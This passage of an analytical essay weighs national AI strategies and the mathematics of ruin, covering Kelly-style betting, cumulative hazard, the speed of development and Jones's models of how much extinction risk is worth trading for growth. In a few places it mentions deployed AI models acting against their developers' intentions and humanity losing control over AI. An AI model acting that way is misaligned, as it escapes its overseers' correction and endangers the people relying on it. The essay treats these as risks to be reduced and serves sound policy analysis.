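Strategists rarely use Kelly's arithmetic, but their proposals imply different ways of dividing the stake. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, sorts experts on AI and national security into three camps. Sprinters expect AGI soon and think the first country to get it will probably dominate permanently. Marathoners expect AI to spread from industry to industry over many years. Sceptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and see similarities to the dot-com bubble.

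Two later papers from RAND, an American research institute, put less weight on winning the AI race. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, recommends resilience to AI accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to be able to avoid disaster however the race goes, even if a rival leads.

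| Strategy | What the country gains | What it gives up | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | The best chance of reaching AGI first | Other long-term defence programmes | AGI arrives soon and the lead lasts |
| Marathon | Wide use of AI and room to change course | Some speed towards AGI | AI spreads gradually |
| Scepticism | Savings, and more ships and conventional weapons | An early position in AI | AI stalls |
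| Resilience | Smaller losses from AI accidents | Some efficiency, and the cost of backups | AI is widespread and accidents are costly |
| Rideout | Security without having to lead | Money that could have gone into the race | A rival gets ahead |

Webster says a sprint could mean scrapping new fighters or submarines. If AGI did not arrive, the United States would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China strengthened its industrial position. Allies could share the cost, but more advanced chips might then reach Chinese companies. Marathoners would control costs and build smaller data centres closer to users. They could also prepare a site for a much larger one in case they needed to sprint later.

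Webster recommends the marathon for now because it would let the United States speed up or slow down as it learned more. Webster considers scepticism the riskiest approach because sceptics can do little to protect themselves except watch AI's progress, which is hard to spot in time. For example, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in less than two years.

The horse race supports this ranking only if fast AGI is fairly likely. Suppose sprinters split their stake 80/15/5 between fast AGI, gradual spread and a plateau, while sceptics split theirs 5/25/70. If the true chances are 20/50/30, sprinters typically end up with 42% of what they would have had by matching their split to those chances, and sceptics with 69%. Sceptics do worse than sprinters only if the chance of fast AGI is above about 32%. Webster thought AGI was unlikely in the near term, so scepticism would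 be the riskiest approach mainly if arriving late to AGI did lasting damage that money could not repair.

AI has advanced quickly since Webster wrote in August 2025. A government that has since raised its estimate of the probability of fast AGI from 20% to 40% should double the share of its stake on that future to 40%, which is still half of the sprinters' 80%.

### Resilience and riding out a rival's lead

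Jackson argues that the country that benefits most from AI may not be the one that develops it first. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. As AI agents spread through such systems, countries will have to subtract the cost of accidents from the benefits. In Jackson's illustration, the country that develops AI second has accident costs 5% lower than the first country's and eventually overtakes it.

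This result depends heavily on the size of the accident costs. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, the winner starts five years early, and accidents cost the winner 95 a year. The winner gains 5 a year. The second country's accidents cost 90.25, so it gains 9.75 a year and catches up in total gains about ten years after the winner started. If accidents cost the winner only 20 a year, the two countries gain 80 and 81 a year, and the second catches up 405 years after the winner started. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when accident costs are low. His illustration also assumes that an early lead does not widen over time, which sprinters dispute.

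Still, resilience is useful in more futures than a frontier data centre is, because accidents can spread to countries that never entered the race. Jackson suggests limiting what AI agents can access and how fast they can act, and keeping ways to run power grids and other infrastructure without AI. Individual companies may do too little of this, since other companies' failures could hurt them anyway. Jackson says companies can solve this by cooperating, or governments can take the lead.

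The rideout strategy is closer to insurance against losing. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. They reject an all-out race as a serious danger in itself, but they do not propose to slow AI development, as threats to sabotage a rival's projects might. They take inspiration from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as the missile submarine, which could survive a surprise attack and so gave the other side less reason to launch one.

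Such insurance can be worth buying even if it loses money on average. Suppose a rival's lead would reduce a country to a tenth of its bankroll. By spending 5% of the bankroll on defences, the country could keep 60% of the rest if the rival did take the lead. A risk-neutral government would pay for the defences only if the chance of a rival's lead was above about 10%, while a government that maximised log growth would pay if it was above about 3%.

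### The case for concentration

A country that splits its frontier effort may end up without a competitive model. Suppose it has $100 billion for frontier training and a competitive model costs $60 billion. If it divides the money equally between two laboratories, neither can afford to build one, while a single laboratory could build one and have $40 billion left. Training is also largely a fixed cost, so the cost per user falls as more people use a model.

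Concentration is even more valuable if a lead reinforces itself. Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay, that the leader in superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. He also thought that democracies needed a healthy lead to have any margin for error during a dangerous period. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) leaves open whether rivals would erode an economic lead, as they did with earlier technologies.

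There are reasons to doubt that any country would gain a decisive lead. An essay in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that getting AGI first would bring a smaller military advantage than people expect, because armed forces constantly adapt to their enemies. Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no country can be confident of winning, because new methods keep changing what matters in AI and governments do not know how much their rivals know. Chinese hackers, for example, spent years inside important American infrastructure before anyone noticed. Drexler prefers early cooperation on verification, safety standards and defensive technology, which would probably help every country, whichever was ahead.

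Beliefs about first-mover advantage strongly affect what officials want to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

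Economies of scale are a good reason to have one large frontier programme instead of several small ones, but not to spend the whole national stake on it. A country can concentrate its frontier spending in one programme and still prepare for AI to spread gradually or plateau.

Putting everything into the frontier programme makes more sense if the programme would keep its value without AGI. In the earlier example, the data centre returned only 0.2 times its cost without AGI, so the country needed a 91% chance of AGI to justify the bet. If the data centre returned 0.9 times its cost, a 40% chance would be enough. A return of 0.9 is probably too generous, because the chips would soon be out of date. If only the buildings and power supply, about a third of the cost, kept their value, the country would need an 84% chance.

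## How the chance of ruin adds up and how speed changes it

A country can bet a sensible amount on AI and still ruin itself by moving too fast, or perhaps too slowly. How much speed matters depends on how the chance of ruin builds up over time. The simplest case is gambler's ruin, a problem mathematicians have studied since the seventeenth century.

### Gambler's ruin and reserves

Suppose a gambler bets one unit at a time at even money, wins 55% of the bets and stops only when the money runs out. Let *r* be the chance that the gambler ever falls one unit below the starting point. That happens at once if the first bet loses. If the first bet wins, the gambler has to fall by one unit twice, which has a chance of *r*². So

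*r* = 0.45 + 0.55*r*²

The solutions are 1 and 0.45/0.55, or about 0.818. The smaller one applies because the odds favour the gambler, so a fall is not certain. Losing a reserve of *n* units means falling by one unit *n* times, which has a chance of 0.818ⁿ. The table gives the chance of eventually losing everything for this gambler and two others with different odds.

| Reserve | Wins 51% of bets | Wins 55% | Wins 60% |
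|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 82% | 37% | 13% |
| 10 units | 67% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 20 units | 45% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

Doubling the reserve squares the chance of ruin. Halving every bet has the same effect, since the reserve then covers twice as many losses. But a reserve does little for a gambler with almost no edge, and one who wins half the bets or fewer will eventually lose a reserve of any size.

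A Kelly bettor cuts the stake after each loss, but this gambler does not. Governments often can't cut theirs either, because a half-built data centre is useless. If a programme has a fixed minimum size, whether it survives a run of early failures depends on reserves such as unused borrowing capacity.

Winning also makes the gambler safer. Someone who starts with 5 units has a 37% chance of ruin, but that falls to 1.8% once they reach 20. That is why this gambler can bet forever and still have a 63% chance of never going broke. But no reserve of money protects a country against extinction, so long-run survival requires the risk of extinction to fall over time.

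### When small risks add up to certainty

The hazard rate is the chance of ruin per unit of time, given survival so far. A country with a hazard rate of 1% a year has to survive every year, so its chance of lasting 40 years is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, and its chance of ruin is 33%.

When yearly hazards are small, they can be added up. The total is the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the chance of survival is about *e*⁻ᴴ. Forty years at 1% give a cumulative hazard of 0.4 and a 33% chance of ruin. If the hazard instead starts at 1% and halves every five years, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.01 × 5 ÷ ln 2 = 0.072, so the chance of ruin over all future years is about 7%.

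| Yearly hazard | Ruin within 40 years | Ruin at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 33% | 100% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 4% | 100% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every 20 years | 19% | 25% |
| Starts at 1% and halves every five years | 7% | 7% |

In the second row, the hazard is 1% in the first year, 0.5% in the second and 0.33% in the third. It keeps falling, but too slowly for the sum of the yearly hazards to stay finite, so ruin is eventually certain. But the chance of ruin is only about 7% after a thousand years, and it takes roughly 10³⁰ years to reach 50%. A government that plans for centuries should prefer this path to the third one, even though the third offers a 75% chance of lasting for ever.

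Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that if even a tiny risk of ruin is repeated, the chance of ruin approaches 100%. Someone who accepts a one-in-10,000 risk because it seems reasonable has the same reason to accept the next one. They conclude that people should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

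This is true of a risk that stays at one in 10,000, although the chance of ruin takes about 6,900 exposures to reach 50%. But ruin is not certain if the hazards shrink fast enough, as they do in the last two rows of the table. The gambler who wins 55% of bets also keeps taking risks forever, but will probably never go broke.

Still, the argument is a good reason not to judge risks one at a time. A government that approves a hundred separate one-in-10,000 risks of ruin every year has accepted about a 1% chance of ruin each year, perhaps without noticing. It could avoid this by setting a limit on total risk. If it allowed 1% in the first decade and halved the allowance every decade after that, the total would never exceed 2%.

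Limits on the rate of risk are a weaker safeguard than a cumulative budget, which would limit the total directly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk that each leading AI company may take, for example at 1% a month. Three companies at that cap would together have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) notes that a slightly higher ceiling would allow a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. The actual chance is 8% in one of Gan's simulated policies, because the rate of risk is usually well below the ceiling.

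Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts for ever, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs every finite gain. This argument has the same problem as the logarithm of zero. If every option carries some chance of extinction, every option has infinite expected harm. They reply that some risks are practically zero, since the earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years. But someone must then decide how small a risk has to be to count as zero, which takes the kind of judgement about probabilities that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

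Their precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an action, but only where the harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. They wanted severe restrictions on genetically modified crops but not on nuclear energy, whose dangers they considered more limited and better understood. By the same test, a country could use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for the risk of a crash in AI shares, but the principle would apply to the risk of losing control over AI.

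### Risk per year and risk per step

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk, which grows with time, from step risk, which grows with progress. An AI model in use poses a state risk because it can act against its developers' intentions in any month, so the danger depends on how many months it is used. Training a stronger model with unknown properties is a step risk, since it is dangerous each time someone does it, however long they waited beforehand. Toby Ord, another philosopher, calls step risk "transition risk", as Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

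Suppose a country has to take 20 steps to reach transformative AI, and each has a 1% chance of ruin. The total chance of ruin is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, whether the steps take five years or fifty. Speed therefore matters only if moving faster makes each step riskier or if delay exposes the country to other dangers.

| Assumption | 20 steps in 5 years | 20 steps in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a step and no other danger | 18% | 18% |
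| 1% a step and 0.5% a year from other dangers | 20% | 36% |
| The same, but haste doubles the risk per step | 35% | 36% |

In this example, the fast path is safer unless haste more than doubles the risk of each step.

There are good reasons to think haste raises the chance of ruin. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, point out that scaling up a technology slowly leaves time to pass laws, build institutions and find technical remedies, such as better AI safety methods. They also suggest that harms become harder to mitigate as a technology spreads.

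Delay has dangers of its own. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. The comparison fits a country less well, because a country outlives its citizens and their deaths from old age do not ruin it.

Gan's model includes both kinds of risk. It covers the period between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. The model uses the AI Futures Project's judgements that, at full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan assumes that half of the hazard comes from time and half from steps. A year of safety research at the usual rate builds up knowledge that cuts the hazard at each later stage to about 36% of what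 it would have been.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down raises the chance of catastrophe. Cutting the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 7.7% would stretch the period to 30 months. Each step would be as dangerous as before, and the extra months of exposure would raise the chance by 5.4 percentage points. When Gan instead assumes that safety research works, a similar rule that also moves computing power into that research lowers the chance by 15 to 71 points, depending on how the research works. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), estimates that at full speed one extra month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.083, which would reduce a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 73%.

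A pause can reduce risk even if safety research is useless, because computing power keeps growing while the lab waits. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points under this assumption. The lab waits with a fairly harmless model, then uses its extra computing power to pass quickly through the stages where the models are most dangerous. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the lab is then waiting with a dangerous model. If haste makes each step riskier, the rapid catching up after an early pause could cancel its benefit.

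### Why faster growth might lower total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress can reduce the chance of ruin. They begin with a world in which the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. The total hazard is then the yearly hazard at each level multiplied by the years spent there, summed over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time at every level, so it lowers the total if the total is finite. If the total is infinite, ruin is certain at any speed, so faster progress doesn't raise the long-run risk.

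Stopping is the worst choice in this model. A country that froze technology at a hazard of 0.1% a year would face that hazard forever, with an even chance of ruin within about 700 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons again.

If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and grows by 2% annually, a sudden leap forward that skips the first ten years of progress removes a cumulative hazard of 0.011. In the paper's main simulation, this raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 66%. The gain is small because ten years is a small part of the dangerous period.

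They argue that the hazard eventually falls because richer societies will pay more for safety, since extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose. Risk therefore rises at first and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve after the economist Simon Kuznets's similar curve for inequality. Whether the hazard falls fast enough for survival to be possible depends on the risk aversion coefficient, *γ*. If *γ* is above 1, survival is possible because the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough as people get richer. If *γ* is exactly 1, the hazard eventually shrinks in proportion to 1 divided by time, as in the second row of the earlier table, and ruin is certain. The simulation uses a *γ* of 1.5, and the hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now.

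The argument is weaker as a case for racing to build AI, because it concerns faster progress in every technology at once. An AI race speeds up one technology, perhaps more than its safeguards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that selective policies can do better, for instance by supporting vaccines while discouraging methods for engineering pathogens. They also stress that their argument does not favour light regulation, because one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model is by bringing strict regulation sooner.

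The result can also reverse if safety improves with time rather than with technology. Suppose that after *t* years the yearly hazard is 1% multiplied by the level of technology and divided by (1 + *t*)². If technology grows as (1 + *t*)⁰·⁵, the cumulative hazard over all time is 0.02, which gives about a 2% chance of ruin. If it grows as (1 + *t*)¹·⁵, the cumulative hazard is infinite and ruin is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a general version of this example. It resembles Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which safety work advances at a fixed rate however fast developers go. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about whether more capable AI would do most of the safety work or whether people and institutions have to do it at their own pace.

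Risk per step complicates the argument further. Suppose the yearly hazard rises with the speed of progress raised to the power *ζ* (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard by 2 to the power *ζ* but halves the time exposed to it.

| *ζ* | Effect of doubling speed on cumulative hazard | Chance of ruin over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | 13% |
| 1 | No change | 18% |
| 2 | Doubles | 33% |

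If a government responds well to danger, faster progress may lower total risk even when *ζ* is somewhat above 1. This works best when one safeguard covers many experiments. For example, testing a city's wastewater for new diseases protects against a leak from any of its laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

A revised version of the paper, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner published in December 2025, concludes that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may be high. But a rate above zero can still be far below full speed, and the paper says the safest rate may be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. The business newsletter 2PM quotes that passage, yet it goes further than the paper supports when it writes in *Strategy* (2026) that "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." A faster path may also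 bring the most dangerous years closer, so people who care mainly about the near future may have reason to slow down, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in their 2025 slides.

### Whether falling behind is also ruin

Some American officials and commentators think falling behind China is the greater danger. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* that Congressman Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks worry that China is eroding the American lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agrees with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Amodei expects Chinese projects to neglect the risk of misalignment, and thinks they could dominate democracies militarily if they avoided disaster.

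Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, makes the strongest claim about permanence. In a podcast interview quoted in Thiessen's *Washington Post* column *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026), he argues that the United States could always have closed a gap in missiles by building more, but a country that falls behind in self-improving AI may find it "impossible" to ever catch up. Anduril sells AI-driven weapons and would benefit if governments believed this, but the claim could still be true.

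If Brose is right, the precautionary principle cannot settle how fast to go, because both racing and stopping could lead to irreversible ruin.

But self-improving AI does not by itself make a lead permanent. Suppose a leader's AI doubles in capability after 12 months, again after six more and again after three more, and a follower uses the same methods three months later. At month 12 the leader has a capability of 2 and the follower about 1.7. By month 21 the leader has 8 and the follower 4. The gap in capability has grown from about 0.3 to 4, but the follower still reaches every level three months after the leader. For the loss to be permanent, the leader must either use those three months to stop the follower or have some advantage, such as more chips, that lengthens the delay.

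Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. One country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more robots, better cyber defences or wider use of AI in its factories. Bauschard also asks why anyone should expect the United States to remain in control of AI if it became powerful enough to make all these advantages irrelevant.

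Given these doubts, it seems reasonable to treat falling behind as a possible form of ruin, but a less likely one than the loudest advocates of that view suggest.

### A toy model of speed

A simple model with invented numbers can show how a country might balance the danger of haste against the danger of being overtaken. Let *s* be the country's speed, from 0 (standstill) to 1 (maximum). Haste creates a yearly hazard of 4% × *s*², and the danger of being overtaken adds 1% × (1 − *s*)².

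The total hazard is 4% a year at full speed and 1% at a standstill. As *s* rises, the hazard from haste grows at a rate of 8*s* and the hazard from being overtaken falls at a rate of 2(1 − *s*). The total is lowest where these rates are equal, at *s* = 0.2, where it is 4% × 0.04 + 1% × 0.64 = 0.8% a year.

If *a* is the coefficient for haste and *b* is the coefficient for being overtaken, the safest speed is *b*/(*a* + *b*) and the lowest hazard is *ab*/(*a* + *b*).

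| Haste (*a*) | Being overtaken (*b*) | Safest speed | Yearly hazard at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.80% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.33 | 0.67% |
| 4% | 0.5% | 0.11 | 0.44% |
| 4% | 4% | 0.50 | 2.00% |
| 1% | 4% | 0.80 | 0.80% |

The safest speed depends only on how dangerous haste is relative to being overtaken. If haste is four times as dangerous, the safest speed is 0.2, and if being overtaken is four times as dangerous, it is 0.8. Full speed is safest only if haste carries no danger.

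Even at the safest speed, the chance of ruin over 40 years is 27%, compared with 33% at a standstill and 80% at full speed. To do much better, the country has to reduce the dangers themselves. Halving the danger of haste, perhaps through safety research, lowers the annual hazard from 0.80% to 0.67%. Halving the danger of being overtaken lowers it to 0.44%, because slowing down also becomes safer. This supports RAND's rideout strategy, which aims to make a rival's lead survivable. If being overtaken were the larger danger, safety research would help more.

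The model treats extinction and subordination as equally bad. If a country thought subordination was half as bad as extinction, it could give it half the weight, which would lower the safest speed to 0.11. The model also leaves out the benefits of AI, assumes the country knows both coefficients, and holds the rival's behaviour fixed.

A moderate speed is safest here partly because both hazard formulas contain a square, so the first small increase in speed adds almost no danger from haste. If the hazards were linear, at 4% × *s* and 1% × (1 − *s*), a standstill would be safest, and swapping the coefficients would make full speed safest. A country therefore needs to know how the dangers change between the extremes as well as how large they are at each end.

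The result changes again if the danger ends once AI reaches a certain level, for instance because advanced AI solves the remaining safety problems. Suppose reaching that level takes ten years at full speed and proportionally longer at lower speeds. The safest speed is then the one that minimises the yearly hazard divided by *s*, which is √(*b*/(*a* + *b*)), or about 0.45. At that speed, the danger would last about 22 years and the total chance of ruin would be 22%. At a speed of 0.2, which had the lowest yearly hazard, the danger would last 50 years and the total chance of ruin would be 33%, the same as at full speed.

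## How much extinction risk a planner would trade for growth

The safest speed for AI development may not be the best, because AI may also make people much richer. Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) examines how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for a given rise in living standards. It is the published version of the 2023 working paper that valued a year of life at about six times average consumption.

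### When to switch AI off

A planner decides how many years, *T*, to run an advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and the hazard rate of extinction is *δ*. If consumption starts at 1, it reaches *c* = *e*ᵍᵀ after *T* years, and humanity has a chance of *e*⁻ᵟᵀ of surviving that long. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. Survivors then consume *c* every year forever, and death has a utility of 0.

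If *u*(*c*) is the utility of a year of life at consumption *c*, the planner maximises

*e*⁻ᵟᵀ × *u*(*c*)

The size of the population and the discount rate, which gives less weight to later years, multiply this whole expression, so neither affects the best *T*. The logarithm of the expression is −*δT* + ln *u*(*c*). An extra year of AI lowers the first term by *δ*. It raises the second by *g* × *cu*′(*c*)/*u*(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The two effects balance when

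*u*(*c*) ÷ (*cu*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, which Jones calls *v*(*c*). Dividing *u*(*c*) by *u*′(*c*) converts the utility of a year of life into money, and dividing by *c* converts the money into years of consumption. For Americans today, *v*(*c*) is about 6. If *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%, the planner should run the AI until *v*(*c*) reaches 10. Running it for another year would then raise consumption by 10% but bring a 1% chance of losing something worth ten times consumption, so the gain and the expected loss are equal.

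The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on the risk aversion coefficient, *γ*. With logarithmic utility, *v*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*. This reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, after consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years. When *γ* is 2, *v*(*c*) = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption has risen only 57%.

| *γ* | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
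|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 times | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

Jones gives results for risk aversion of 1, 2 and 3, and the row for 1.5 uses the same formula. That row may be the most realistic, since the blogger harsimony puts people's measured risk aversion at around 1.5 in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024).

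If *δ* is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so none of these planners should start. Jones calls both values of *δ* "completely made up", and nobody could tell them apart in practice. The growth rate is also uncertain. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not speed up much until AI can do the vast majority of the tasks that still hold production back, while the dangers may come sooner. If AI brought growth of 5% a year at a hazard of 1%, the ratio would again be 5, and the planner should refuse.

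The 6 also depends on which estimate of consumption is used. Jones gets it by dividing $250,000 by consumption of about $40,000 a person, but a later paper by Jones puts American consumption at $56,000. With that figure, a year of life is worth about 4.5 years of consumption, and the planner with logarithmic utility no longer refuses to run the AI at a hazard of 2%, but runs it for about five years and accepts a 10% chance of extinction.

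### Safer AI and larger gambles

With logarithmic utility, a lower yearly hazard leads the planner to accept a higher total risk.

| Yearly hazard | Logarithmic utility: years of AI | Total risk | *γ* = 2: years of AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 3% |

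A planner with logarithmic utility accepts a cumulative hazard of 1 − 6*δ*/*g*. As AI gets safer, this approaches 1, a 63% chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever *g* and *δ* are.

The model also breaks down in the bottom row. After 940 years of 10% growth, consumption would be a 41-digit multiple of today's, which has no physical meaning. The planner still values this growth because each further 10% adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. This seems to me a good reason not to use logarithmic utility for gambles this large, even though it works well enough for ordinary investments.

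### Why Kelly refuses the same gamble

A strict Kelly bettor, who also maximises a logarithm, would reject any chance of extinction because the logarithm of zero wealth is minus infinity. Jones avoids this by applying the logarithm only to people who are alive and giving death a utility of 0. Life at today's consumption has a utility of 6, so utility falls to 0 when consumption falls to *e*⁻⁶, or about 0.25%, of today's level. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, Jones's planner therefore treats death as equivalent to living on about $100 a year.

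This is equivalent to treating extinction as if it left a small fraction of wealth. Growth theory offered no reason to choose one fraction over another, but Jones derives it from how much Americans appear to value their own lives. If the fraction is 0.25%, a planner would accept up to a 10.4% chance of extinction in return for doubled consumption.

But economists usually estimate the value of a life from choices about small risks to individuals, such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If someone would accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000, we can't infer how much they would want for a one-in-three chance, let alone for a one-in-three chance that their children and everyone else die too.

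Jones acknowledges part of this problem. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same danger either way. Many people think extinction is worse. If the planner gave deaths from extinction twice the weight, the condition for stopping would be *v*(*c*) = *g*/2*δ*. At a hazard of 1% that ratio is 5, so even the planner with logarithmic utility should never start.

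### Infinite consumption and longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year forever. With AI, there is some chance that everyone dies at once; otherwise, consumption grows at 10% a year. The effective discount rate is 2%, which combines 1% for time and births with 1% for each person's yearly chance of dying.

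When *γ* is 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which never exceeds 7. A constant utility of 7 a year, discounted at 2%, is worth 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350. The planner subtracts from this the discounted value of the shortfall, 1/*c*, which shrinks as consumption grows. At 2% growth the shortfall is worth 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 25, leaving 325. At 10% growth it is worth 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, leaving 341.7. The highest risk worth accepting for the faster growth is therefore 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

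If AI brings a singularity, defined here as immediate infinite consumption, the future is worth the full 350. The highest acceptable risk then rises only to 1 − 325/350 = 7.1%. Infinite wealth adds little because people today already have six sevenths of the highest possible utility, and ordinary growth would bring their descendants most of the rest.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
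|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 1 or less, utility is unbounded, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing. When *γ* is 2 in his model, raising growth from 10% to 30% lifts the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 6.3%. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result with a richer set of scenarios, in which AI takes over the main economic decisions and output grows by 20–30% a year. With realistic risk aversion, their planner would pay a great deal to lower the risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop transformative AI at all if some risk had to remain. Only unbounded utility reverses this, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

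Utility may not have a fixed ceiling. The richest person in 1900 could not buy antibiotics, so new inventions may improve life in ways that more spending on existing goods cannot. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 and brought infinite consumption, the future would be worth 400 and the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 19%.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than any amount of growth does. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The effective discount rate falls to 1.5%, the future with AI is worth about 458, and the acceptable risk when *γ* is 2 rises to 1 − 325/458 = 29%. The acceptable risk rises this much because longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". An extra century of life is worth about as much to a rich person as to a poor one, so the gain does not shrink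 as the utility curve flattens.

Putting more weight on the future can justify very large extinction risks if AI lengthens lives. Jones lowers the effective discount rate without AI to 0.55%. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk when *γ* is 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more value. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. This is because the discount rate with AI is then only 0.05%, which makes a constant stream of utility worth 11 times as much as at 0.55%.

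Jones shows that the effect of longer lives does not depend on permanently faster population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, a planner who adds up everyone's utility without discounting would accept a 50% chance of extinction. But this calculation treats the extra century one person gains as full compensation for a life someone else never lives. A government that rejects that exchange should pay little attention to the 50% or the 91%. Many medical advances will presumably arrive without advanced AI, only later, so the model also attributes to AI gains that a more cautious country would partly get anyway.

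### How much to spend on safety

Neither model lets the planner make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive regardless and asks what a country should pay to reduce the danger. Jones begins with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up about 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

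If the country spends a share *s* of its GDP on safety, the best share satisfies

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *η* (eta) is the percentage fall in the risk of extinction when safety spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the total risk over the period, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones's cautious figures are *η* = 0.01, *δ* = 1% and *V* = 180, which give a share of about 1.8% of GDP.

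The full model gives much larger numbers. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
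| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Planner also values one future generation | 29.5% |

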